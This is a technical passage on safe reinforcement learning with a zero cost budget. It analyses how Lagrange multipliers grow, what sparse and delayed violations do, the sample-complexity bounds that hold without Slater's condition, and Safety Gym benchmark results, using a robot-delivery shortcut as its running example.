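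A decay term can make the multiplier depend on continued violations. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running sum climbs quickly when the constraint is tight and the initial policy unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average that gradually discounts old costs. Suppose such an average, multiplied by a gain $K$, alone sets $\lambda$. In a steady state $\lambda = K J_c$, so holding $\lambda$ at the threshold $1/p$ requires a permanent cost of $J_c = 1/(pK)$. If the violations stopped for good, the average would decay to zero and the policy would again benefit from taking the shortcut.

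Common implementations also change how fast $\lambda$ rises. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, describes updating $\lambda$ with the Adam optimiser and gives a step size of 0.035 in its example. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so if the cost is steady, $\lambda$ rises by about 0.035 per update, whether the cost is high or low. The page of the same name for OmniSafe, another library, has an example run of 10 million steps in epochs of 20,000, or 500 updates. Together these settings would bring $\lambda$ to about 17.5, well short of the threshold of 100 for a shortcut with $p = 0.01$.

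### Plain gradient on a softmax policy

Let $q$ be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut, and let $x = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the number that the softmax policy adjusts. The Lagrangian is $q(1 - \lambda p)$. With policy step size $\alpha$, gradient ascent on $x$ and the dual update give

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, q(1-q)(1 - \lambda p), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, p q.$$

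(If the policy keeps a separate number for each route, $2\alpha$ replaces $\alpha$.)

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, the sum of $q$ over all updates would be finite, because $\lambda$ grows by $\eta p q$ at each update. Each change in $x$ is at most a constant times $q$, so $x$ could fall only a finite distance in total. But then $q$ would stay above some positive number and its sum would be infinite, which is a contradiction.

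To find how fast it grows, treat the steps as small and divide one update by the other:

$$\frac{dx}{d\lambda} = \frac{\alpha}{\eta p}(1-q)(1-\lambda p).$$

Starting from $\lambda = 0$ and $x = x_0$, this integrates to

$$x + e^x = x_0 + e^{x_0} + \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\left(\frac{\lambda}{p} - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right).$$

The bracket grows until $\lambda = 1/p$ and returns to zero at $\lambda = 2/p$. While $\lambda$ is below $1/p$, the robot learns to take the shortcut. Updates above $1/p$ must first undo that learning, so the robot does not become as cautious as it was at the start of training until $\lambda$ reaches $2/p$.

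After that $x$ keeps falling and $e^x$ becomes negligible. Leaving out the constant that depends on the starting point, we get

$$\lambda \approx \frac1p + \sqrt{\frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{2\eta}{\alpha}\,|x|}.$$

The robot learns about the shortcut only when it takes the shortcut, so each reduction in $q$ slows the next one. Eventually $q$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, and $|x|$ grows like $\log t$. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore grows like $\sqrt{2(\eta/\alpha)\log t}$.

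This growth is extremely slow. With $p = 0.01$ and $\eta/\alpha = 10$, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 201 after a million updates, barely above the 200 at which the robot regained its initial caution. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the long-run average cost still meets the limit when the multiplier grows without bound, provided it grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of updates.

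### Natural gradient

A *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters change. For this policy that means dividing the gradient by $q(1-q)$, so the policy update becomes

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha(1 - \lambda p).$$

The factor that slowed the plain gradient is gone. Once $\lambda$ is above the threshold, $x$ falls by at least a fixed amount per update and $q$ shrinks geometrically. The total of all future costs is then finite, so $\lambda$ stops. The same small-step calculation gives its final value when it starts from zero and the robot initially takes the shortcut with probability $q_0$:

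$$\lambda_\infty = \frac1p + \sqrt{\frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{2\eta}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{1-q_0}}.$$

The multiplier's final value is always above $2/p$ and is close to it when $\eta/\alpha$ is small, so the multiplier ends at least as far above the threshold as it started below it. With a zero budget it stays at that value, whereas a positive budget would let it drift back down.

The difference between the two gradients is easiest to see with a riskier shortcut. The next table uses $p = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ and a robot that starts with $q = 1/2$. The threshold is 10. All values come from the small-step equations, and the update counts are approximate.

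| Probability of the shortcut | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 1/2 | $\lambda = 20.0$ after 270 updates | $\lambda = 20.0$ after 220 updates |
| 1 in 1,000 | $\lambda = 26.1$ after 7,000 updates | $\lambda = 20.7$ after 280 updates |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $\lambda = 29.9$ after 5 million updates | $\lambda = 20.7$ after 350 updates |

For about the first 100 updates, both robots take the forbidden shortcut increasingly often. Before the robots abandon it, $q$ peaks at 0.82 with the plain gradient and above 0.99 with the natural gradient, which is the faster method.

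### Batches without a violation

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the exact cost. In practice it estimates the cost from a batch of episodes, and most batches may contain no violations. If a policy breaks the rule in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a batch of 100 episodes has no violations with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$.

A batch with no violations leaves $\lambda$ unchanged and gives no information about which actions are dangerous. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the estimated cost gradient is a sum over episodes, with each term multiplied by that episode's cost. If every cost is zero, the sum is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by $\lambda$, however large $\lambda$ is. In nine batches out of ten, the policy update therefore depends only on the reward.

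Averaged over many batches, the gradient is still correct. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut half the time and the shortcut breaks the rule with probability 0.002, which again gives one violation in 1,000 episodes. The threshold is 500. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a batch with one violation pushes the robot away from the shortcut about 20 times as hard as the reward pulls it toward the shortcut. Such batches are rare enough that the average push is only twice the pull, the same as with exact costs.

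But this balance requires the rare batch to move the policy 20 times as far as an ordinary one. PPO and some other algorithms limit how far a single batch can move the policy. In the extreme case where every batch moves it the same distance, the policy takes about nine steps towards the shortcut for every step away from it. Raising $\lambda$ does not change this, because it affects only the size of an update that the algorithm has already capped. This is one way the policy can fluctuate while $\lambda$ only rises.

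The next table shows $\lambda$ over 32 batches containing three violations. The step size is $\eta = 100$, and the second budget equals the policy's true violation rate of 0.001.

| Batches | $\lambda$ at $d = 0$ | $\lambda$ at $d = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 9 clean | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| 1 with a violation | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| 14 clean | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| 1 with a violation | 52.0 | 49.5 |
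| 6 clean | 52.0 | 48.9 |
| 1 with a violation | 53.0 | 49.8 |

At a zero budget, the multiplier rises by 1 with each violation and never falls. At the small positive budget, it falls by 0.1 with every clean batch and rises by 0.9 with every violation. A perfectly safe policy would bring it down from 50 to zero in 500 batches, and the agent might try the shortcut again long after that.

A stretch of batches in which the multiplier stays constant is only weak evidence that the policy satisfies the zero-violation constraint, since the policy in this example has a 37% chance of getting through ten batches in a row without a violation.

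One source of cost signal in a batch with no violations is a *cost critic*, a network trained to predict future cost from each state. If it has learned from earlier violations that the space in front of the kitchen door is dangerous, it can penalise the robot for going there even when nothing goes wrong. This only works if the critic's predictions are accurate. Shmueli and Shperberg give a counterexample with one safe action and one unsafe action that earns more reward. A learned model trained without examples of the violation predicts zero cost for both, so the agent always chooses the unsafe action, and the multiplier rises by the same amount at every update without changing the policy.

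The automaton can supply the other signal. Quint and colleagues observe that costs attached only to violation states are sparse, and add a term based on how close each automaton state is to a violation:

$$c'_t = c_t + \beta\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t-1})\bigr).$$

Here $z_t$ is the automaton state, $\beta$ sets the size of the added term, and $\Phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent usually reaches a violation soon. In the kitchen example, $\Phi$ would be higher for *carrying* than for *not carrying*, so the robot would receive a small cost for picking up the chemical, even in an episode that ends without a violation. The signal does not distinguish between the two routes from there, because the automaton stays in *carrying* on both until the robot reaches the kitchen.

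### Violations that come long after the reward

Discounting makes the multiplier's task harder when the agent gains first and breaks the rule later. Suppose the robot earns its reward of 1 on choosing the shortcut, and any violation comes $T$ steps after that. Seen from the moment of choice, the expected cost is $p\gamma^T$, so the Lagrangian is $q(1 - \lambda p \gamma^T)$ and the threshold becomes

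$$\lambda_{\min} = \frac{1}{p\,\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 500$, the delay raises the threshold by a factor of about 152, from 100 to about 15,200 for $p = 0.01$. Only the time between the gain and the violation matters. If both came at step 500, discounting would shrink them equally and the threshold would still be 100.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a general bound of the same shape. To make any reduction in cost outweigh any gain in reward, it is enough that

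$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T\, H_\Delta\, P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $H_\Delta$ the smallest nonzero difference between two costs, and $P_{\min}$ the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a particular state. With $R_{\max} = H_\Delta = 1$ and $P_{\min} = 0.01$, the bound is about 1.5 million. It is 100 times the robot's threshold because it allows for a reward at every step instead of a single one.

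How long $\lambda$ takes to reach the threshold depends on which cost the dual update uses. Shmueli and Shperberg train the policy on discounted cost but adjust the multiplier with the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, and they point out that the two updates are then not gradients of a single objective. This mismatch helps with the delayed shortcut. Each violation still adds its full amount to $\lambda$, so the robot needs about 152 times as many violations to reach the threshold as it would without the delay. If the dual update also used discounted cost, each violation would add only 1/152 as much, and the robot would need about 23,000 times as many violations as without the delay. Goodall and Belardinelli's eventual discounting removes the cause of these increases.

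It is also hard for the agent to learn which action caused a violation. The usual method of crediting actions mixes observed costs with the critic's predictions. With SafePO's discount of 0.99 and mixing parameter of 0.95, an observed violation reaches an action 50 steps earlier with a direct weight of $(0.99 \times 0.95)^{50}$, or about 5%. At 500 steps the direct weight is practically zero, so the agent can learn about such delayed violations only through the critic.

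### Dividing by one plus the multiplier

A large multiplier also causes numerical trouble, because it makes the policy's updates large. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), in which the constraint is a minimum level of task success, reports that large values and swings can destabilise learning, and keeps the multiplier within fixed bounds. Stooke and colleagues instead divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$. SafePO and OmniSafe do the same with the combined *advantage*, which measures how much better than expected an action turned out:

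$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}.$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't affect which policy is best, since it scales the whole objective by the same positive number. It does affect how fast the agent learns from the reward, which has weight $1/(1+\lambda)$, and from the cost, which has weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 200$ the reward's weight is about 0.5%, and at the delayed shortcut's threshold of 15,200 it is below 0.01%.

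A large $\lambda$ can make the robot overcautious in decisions that involve no risk. Suppose that early in training it has learned to leave the chemical on the shelf, although the corridor route is just as safe and earns 6 more. At $\lambda = 200$, that difference of 6 enters the update as about 0.03, so the robot needs roughly 200 times as many updates of the same step size to learn that delivering the chemical is worthwhile. Adam can partly restore the size of the steps, but only once its running averages no longer contain large cost gradients. Because the whole building shares one multiplier, a single shortcut with a rare or late violation can raise $\lambda$ and slow the learning of every other task.

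Under a positive budget, the reward regains its weight when $\lambda$ falls, but large swings in $\lambda$ still do harm. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's step size to 0.1 with a cost limit of 200, the weight on cost swung between its extremes and returns fell. Under a zero budget, the weight on cost can only approach its upper extreme and stay there. Quint and colleagues describe a related problem with sparse costs in general, where a penalty large enough to make violations rare can lead the agent to become needlessly conservative early on.

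Rescaling also makes the ratchet climb higher. On the shortcut problem, the policy's update is now proportional to

$$\frac{1 - \lambda p}{1 + \lambda}.$$

This is 1 at the start, when the robot is learning to take the shortcut, but it never falls below $-p$, however large $\lambda$ becomes. With $p = 0.01$, the robot can thus learn the shortcut up to 100 times faster than it can unlearn it. Repeating the earlier integration with this factor shows that the robot is back to its initial caution when

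$$(1+p)\log(1+\lambda) = p\lambda.$$

For $p = 0.01$ the solution is about 655, compared with 200 without rescaling, and by then the reward's weight has fallen to 0.15%. The plain and natural gradients give the same result.

Once $\lambda$ is large, the rescaled objective is practically $-J_c$, and raising $\lambda$ further makes almost no difference. This may help to explain why He and colleagues, who saw violations persist at a zero limit, found that negative limits brought no further improvement for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. At a limit of $-0.1$, even a batch with no cost raises $\lambda$ by $0.1\eta$, but $\lambda$ has nothing to multiply in that batch. They offer a similar explanation, that a negative limit applies much the same relative penalty at each update.

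## Proofs about learning from samples without Slater's condition

Proofs that an agent can learn a constrained task from samples usually rely on the Slater margin $\xi$ to bound the multiplier and to convert a small optimisation error into a small violation. Both steps fail as written when the budget is zero. An agent can still drive its average violation towards zero, and in a finite problem it can find every unsafe action in a finite expected number of samples. However, an agent that starts without a model of its environment generally has to break the rule while it learns.

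### What the margin does in a proof

Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, analyse a simple training loop. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The dual update then adjusts the multiplier and clips it to the interval from 0 to a cap $U$. After $T$ rounds the output is a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and follows it. Let $\bar J_r$ and $\bar J_c$ be the mixture's expected reward and cost. With costs between 0 and 1 and a step size of $\eta = U/\sqrt T$, their argument gives (in the present notation, and without a rounding term)

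$$(J_r^* - \bar J_r) + \lambda\,(\bar J_c - d) \ \le\ \frac{U}{\sqrt T} \qquad \text{for every } \lambda \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } U.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ shows that the reward falls short by at most $U/\sqrt T$. To limit the violation, set $\lambda = U$. A policy that exceeds the budget by $v$ may earn more than $J_r^*$, but by no more than $\lambda^* v$, where $\lambda^*$ is an optimal multiplier. Therefore

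$$v \ \le\ \frac{U}{(U - \lambda^*)\sqrt T}.$$

The cap has to be larger than $\lambda^*$, and the margin $\xi$ provides an upper bound on $\lambda^*$. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) assumes Slater's condition specifically to bound the multiplier, using the familiar bound $H/\xi$ for episodes of $H$ steps. With a cap of twice that bound, the violation is at most $2/\sqrt T$ and the reward shortfall is at most $2H/(\xi\sqrt T)$. For $H = 100$ and $\xi = 0.01$, the bound on the shortfall takes 400 million rounds to fall to 1.

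As $\xi$ goes to zero, the cap and the number of rounds both go to infinity. But the inequality for $v$ does not contain $\xi$. It requires only that the cap be above some optimal multiplier, and in a finite problem an optimal multiplier exists even at a zero budget. For the shortcut with violation probability $p$, whose threshold is $1/p$, a cap of $2/p$ is enough. Without the margin, however, the designer cannot calculate a safe cap in advance, because that would require knowing $p$.

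The mixture is a weak output for a safety rule. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that it requires storing every policy from training, and that any one of them may violate the constraint badly. At a zero budget, the mixture also satisfies the rule only if all $T$ policies do, because costs are never negative. The policy from the first round, trained at $\lambda = 0$, breaks the rule by taking the shortcut.

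By our calculation, in the shortcut example with exact costs and a cap of $2/p$, the multiplier takes $\sqrt T/(2p)$ rounds to reach $1/p$, and the robot uses the shortcut in all of them. The mixture's probability of a violation is then $1/(2\sqrt T)$, within a factor of four of the general bound. For $p = 0.01$ and a million rounds, the robot uses the shortcut for 50,000 rounds, and the mixture's violation probability is 0.0005. Every later policy is safe, so the last policy is much safer than the mixture's guarantee, but only because the agent solves each round exactly.

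### The price of meeting a budget exactly

A policy trained to within a small error can still go slightly over budget. The usual remedy is to train with a stricter budget of $d - \kappa$, so that errors of up to $\kappa$ still leave the policy within the original budget $d$. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) adopts this *conservative tightening* from a 2021 paper by Bai and colleagues.

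Tightening costs reward, and the margin determines how much. Suppose the agent follows the best policy within the budget, except that with probability $\kappa/\xi$ it follows the strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$ for the whole episode. Its expected cost is then at most $d - \kappa$, and it loses

$$\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\,\bigl(J_r^* - J_r(\bar\pi)\bigr)$$

in reward. In the kitchen example with $d = 0.1$, tightening by 0.01 lowers the best reward from 6.4 to 6.36, exactly as the formula predicts.

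The construction needs $\kappa$ to be no larger than $\xi$. At a zero budget, $\xi = 0$, so any tightening would make the budget negative. No policy could meet a negative budget, and the proof relies on convergence to a feasible policy. Practitioners do sometimes set a negative limit, which keeps raising the multiplier even without violations. The real budget is still zero, however, so any remaining error in the policy is still a violation.

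The same reasoning explains how sample requirements depend on $\xi$. To keep the lost reward below $\varepsilon$, the tightening $\kappa$ must be proportional to $\varepsilon\xi$. The agent must then estimate costs to within $\kappa$, and since estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, it needs a number proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\kappa^2} \ \propto\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}.$$

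Wei and colleagues prove this rate for long-run average rewards, and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. If the policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the sample requirement drops to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\xi = 0.01$, requiring exact feasibility therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about 10,000. The relaxed version doesn't need a margin because the algorithm creates one by loosening the constraint by $3\varepsilon/8$ and choosing the multiplier's cap from $\varepsilon$ instead of $\xi$.

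For automaton-derived costs, the factor $1/\xi^2$ may be too pessimistic. Suppose a policy breaks the rule with probability close to a small budget $d$, and the safe policies have $\xi = d$. After $n$ episodes, the estimated probability has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. At $d = 0.01$, estimating it to within 10% takes about 10,000 episodes, whereas a cost that varies as widely as possible between 0 and 1 could require 250,000 for the same absolute accuracy. The number of episodes in this calculation grows as $1/d$ rather than $1/d^2$. However, this calculation only covers evaluating a single policy, while the lower bound concerns the hardest learning problem among all costs between 0 and 1.

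Satisfying the constraints exactly *during* training is harder still. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that satisfies them in every episode with high probability, provided the agent knows a strictly feasible policy from the start. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, total violation over training stays below a constant. The paper also shows that dependence on the margin of strict feasibility is unavoidable in both cases.

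A known strictly feasible policy lets the robot explore within its budget. With $d = 0.01$, the robot can try an unknown route in one episode out of a hundred and take the corridor in the rest. Even if the unknown route always leads through the kitchen, the expected cost stays within the budget. With $d = 0$, even if the robot knows the corridor is safe, it can't try another route unless it already knows that route is safe too.

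### A lower bound for learning from recorded data

An *offline* algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't collect more. Chen, Zhang and Wen prove in their Theorem 5.2 that without Slater's condition no such algorithm can guarantee zero violation. For any algorithm and any number of samples $N$, there is a CMDP in which the expected violation is at least of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}}\right\}.$$

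Here $S$ bounds the number of states, and a larger $C$ allows the data to cover the good policies' behaviour more thinly. With everything else fixed, this lower bound decreases only as $1/\sqrt N$.

Their hard problem has no rewards. In each of many decision states, the agent chooses between two actions, each leading to a good state worth $+1$ or a bad state worth $-1$. One action leads to either state with equal probability, while the other leads to the bad state with the slightly higher probability $(1+w)/2$. The equal-probability action differs from state to state, and the agent has to identify it from the data. The constraint requires the expected total value to be at least zero.

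Choosing the fair action everywhere gives exactly zero, and any other policy gives less, so exactly one policy is safe and none is strictly feasible. The agent needs about $1/w^2$ samples to distinguish the two coins. If $w$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, the agent can't distinguish them reliably and chooses wrongly in a constant fraction of the states. Each mistake causes a loss proportional to $w$, which produces the $1/\sqrt N$ rate. The problem changes with $N$ because, for any fixed $w$, the chance of a mistake eventually falls exponentially as data accumulate.

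This construction does not carry over to automaton-derived costs, because it depends on positive and negative values cancelling exactly. Adding 1 to every cost would make them all non-negative, but it would also raise the budget from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With non-negative costs and a zero budget, nothing can cancel, so the constraint forbids every state-action pair that has a positive expected cost. One observed violation proves that a pair is forbidden.

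To see what remains of the lower bound, replace the coins with a pair of routes. One is safe and the other breaks the rule with probability $w$. The robot has $n$ recorded trips along each and must pick one. If the records contain a violation, it picks correctly. Otherwise it can only guess, so its chance of breaking the rule is

$$\tfrac12\, w\,(1-w)^n.$$

The worst case is $w = 1/(n+1)$, which gives about $0.18/n$. For a single pair of coins, a normal approximation gives a worst-case expected shortfall of about $0.24/\sqrt n$. The table compares the two calculations.

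| Samples per action | Coins that must balance | Routes with non-negative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.000018 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00024 | 0.00000018 |

As in Theorem 5.2, therefore, no fixed amount of data guarantees zero violation in every problem with safety rules. But the worst case falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. This worst case exists only because the dangerous route may be arbitrarily close to safe. If every dangerous route had a violation probability of at least 0.01, the robot's chance of missing one after 1,000 trips would be at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

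### Finding the forbidden actions

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) build an algorithm on this difference. The agent receives a damage signal of 0 or 1, and the constraint allows no damage. They observe that the constraint could go into a Lagrangian as an expected cost with a limit of zero, but they choose another approach.

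The agent starts with a table that lists every state-action pair as presumed safe. It repeatedly draws a pair at random from those still presumed safe and samples one transition. It strikes out the pair if the transition causes damage or leads to a state whose actions have all been struck out. The second condition lets the agent rule out actions that cause no damage themselves but can lead to a state where damage is unavoidable. The agent never strikes out a safe pair and never restores a struck-out pair.

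With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of samples before the table is completely correct satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{samples}] \ \le\ (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\bigl(|S||A|+1\bigr).$$

The *lag* $L$ is the largest number of steps before damage from an unsafe action can appear, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. For the kitchen example, which has 12 product states, the bound is about 56,000 samples, assuming four actions, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.01$ for illustration. The paper calls the bound loose.

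The paper defines *exposure* as the number of times the agent samples an unsafe pair during learning, whether or not damage follows. Exposure is finite on average and obeys the same bound. In the simplest case of a single decision, an action that causes damage with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ tries on average to do so, and is eliminated the first time it does. A shortcut with $p = 0.01$ would therefore be eliminated after about 100 trips and one violation. Under the dual update with $\eta = 1$, each violation adds 1 to the multiplier, so the robot needs 100 violations, or about 10,000 trips, before the multiplier reaches the threshold of 100.

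The advantage is greater when a violation requires several unlikely events. Suppose the shortcut breaks the rule only after two slips, each with probability 0.01, and the robot has only one action available between them. Waiting for a complete violation takes 10,000 trips on average. A learner that can sample the in-between state directly discovers the danger there after about 100 tries, and discovers that the shortcut can lead there after about 100 tries of the shortcut.

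That calculation relies on the paper's strongest assumption, that the agent can sample any state-action pair on request. A simulator allows this, but it is hard to put a real robot in the middle of a slip. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions. The algorithm runs without knowing $\rho$, but the agent needs $\rho$ to decide when to stop. Until then, an action that has never caused damage is only presumed safe.

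In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot crosses a room without touching the walls or an obstacle. An agent that had already learned the table reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning, with only a penalty for collisions, reached it in 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent learning the table, in which every collision counted as damage.

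### Total violation of order $\sqrt T$

For an agent that learns only from its own episodes, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that needs no margin. When costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, both the regret and the total violation over $T$ episodes are of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The best earlier guarantee without a margin for an algorithm of this type was of order $T^{3/4}$. At a million episodes, the two rates are 1,000 and about 32,000, before constants.

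After each episode, the algorithm estimates the cost of every action, subtracts a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often, and chooses among the policies that meet the constraint under these optimistic estimates. It has no multiplier. With high probability, the truly feasible policies also meet the constraint under the optimistic estimates, so the proof does not require a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. As the estimates improve, the violation per episode shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, so the total over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt T$.

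The paper distinguishes ordinary total violation, in which very safe episodes can offset earlier bad ones, from *positive* violation, in which they can't. It proves the $\sqrt T$ rate for both. With a zero budget and non-negative costs, the two are equal because no episode can have a negative cost.

For the robot, the total violation is the expected number of episodes in which it breaks the rule. Ignoring constants, a $\sqrt T$ bound allows 1,000 such episodes in a million and 10,000 in a hundred million. The average per episode goes to zero, but the total can grow without limit. Castellano and colleagues obtain a finite total exposure under stronger assumptions.

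Part of the difference comes from the optimism. The bonus treats a cost as an average to be estimated, so one observed violation doesn't rule out an action. Our example is a single decision with 48 state-action pairs in the formula, a million episodes, a failure probability of 0.01 for the guarantee, and a shortcut with $p = 0.01$. By our calculation, the bonus exceeds the shortcut's expected cost until the robot has taken the shortcut about 460,000 times and caused about 4,600 violations. The constraint alone would not stop the robot before then.

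The paper also covers costs that an adversary may change between episodes. Total violation still grows more slowly than $T$ without Slater's condition. The guaranteed reward is a fraction $\alpha = \rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward, where $\rho$ is now a kind of Slater margin. With non-negative costs and a zero budget, $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are both zero, so the reward guarantee is empty.

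### Penalising a large multiplier

Another way to manage without a cap is to make large multipliers expensive. Lu and colleagues add the term $\frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the function that the multiplier minimises, with a small positive weight $\mu$. The dual update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ (1-\eta\mu)\lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier now decays a little in every round. This decay and an entropy bonus for the policy damp the oscillations, which makes it possible to prove that the final policy, instead of a mixture, is close to optimal.

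The decay also prevents the violation from reaching zero while the multiplier is still needed. At a steady state with a positive multiplier, the decay and the excess cost must balance:

$$J_c - d = \mu\lambda.$$

The robot therefore has to keep breaking the rule at a zero budget, as it did with the weighted average of past costs. Here $1/\mu$ takes the place of the gain.

In the two-route example, without the entropy bonus, the function to minimise is $\max(0,\,1-\lambda p) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$. If $\mu \le p^2$, the minimum is at $\lambda = 1/p$, and the violation is

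$$\mu\lambda = \frac{\mu}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\mu = 10^{-6}$, the robot takes the shortcut 1% of the time and breaks the rule once in 10,000 episodes. If $\mu$ is larger than $p^2$, the minimum is at $\lambda = p/\mu$, which is below the threshold, so the robot takes the shortcut every time and the violation is $p$. This happens even at $\mu = 0.001$, where the multiplier settles at 10 instead of 100.

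Lu and colleagues show that the penalty leaves a violation of at most a constant times $\mu$. Their proof assumes Slater's condition, which limits $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/\xi$. Without a margin, $1/p$ replaces that constant and can be arbitrarily large.

A smaller $\mu$ reduces the violation but slows convergence. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, Lu and colleagues set $\mu$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, they need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations if the agent nearly solves the policy problem in each round, and $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if it takes a single policy step per round from a good starting point. These results assume exact evaluations. For an agent that must explore and estimate everything from episodes, Tran and colleagues use the same kind of penalty and improve an earlier bound from $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$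 episodes in finite problems. A target error ten times smaller still requires a million times as many episodes. The proof also still uses $\xi$ to set the multiplier's range.

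## Benchmark experiments with the cost limit set to zero

In simulated robot benchmarks, algorithms that can hold the average cost near a small positive limit usually still cause some violations when the limit is zero. Two early studies eliminated these violations by assigning cost before the robot reached danger. With a zero limit, a 2025 algorithm causes almost no violations on the easier tasks, but it still causes them in a fifth to a third of episodes on the harder ones. Sparse cost signals are better supported as an explanation for the violations than the failure of Slater's condition, although most of the experiments change several things at once.

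### Limits of 0.5, 0 and below

He and colleagues ran their tests in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal or pushes a box there. Some areas of the floor are *hazards*, which the robot can cross but must pay a cost to enter. They compared two algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with the dual update. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) has no multiplier that builds up over training. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, $\pi_k$, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit:

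$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_c] \ \le\ d.$$

The second term is the predicted change in cost. If no nearby policy meets the condition, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as far as possible and ignores the reward.

With a limit of 0.5, the average cost per episode fell to 0.5 under both algorithms. With a limit of 0, neither algorithm reached zero even after training had converged. Part of this contrast is arithmetic. He and colleagues observed that the cost oscillates around the limit instead of staying below it. Fluctuations around 0.5 can average out, but cost can't go below zero, so any fluctuation at a zero limit leaves a positive average. (The hazard cost in these tests measures how deep inside the hazard the robot is, so a cost of 0.5 doesn't mean a violation in every second episode.)

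If the algorithms simply overshoot their limits, a stricter limit should reduce violations, so He et al. tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed.

The two update rules explain the difference. In CPO, the limit directly restricts the next policy. After a batch with no violations, CPO with a limit of 0 can increase reward as long as the predicted cost doesn't rise. With a limit of −0.1, the same batch is 0.1 over the limit, so CPO must find a nearby policy whose predicted cost is 0.1 lower or take a recovery step. The further the limit is below zero, the more often CPO takes recovery steps, until reward plays almost no part in training. In PPO-Lagrangian, a negative limit only raises a multiplier that is already large.

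### Costs that give earlier warning

The other explanation that He and colleagues tested was that the signal is too sparse, since the robot pays only once it is inside a hazard. They replaced the hazard cost with a charge for every step towards the nearest hazard. With $\delta_t$ for the distance to that hazard, the new cost was

$$c_t = \max(\delta_{t-1} - \delta_t,\ 0).$$

CPO soon stopped causing violations, but its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations with a good reward. A likely reason is that this cost penalises approaching a hazard, even if the robot never enters it. Moving from 1 metre away to half a metre away, for example, incurs a cost of 0.5. Driving to a goal nearly always brings the robot closer to some hazard, so a strict zero limit rules out almost everything except standing still. CPO is designed to enforce that limit. PPO-Lagrangian only penalises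 the approach, so the robot can still drive towards a goal when reaching it is worth more than the penalty.

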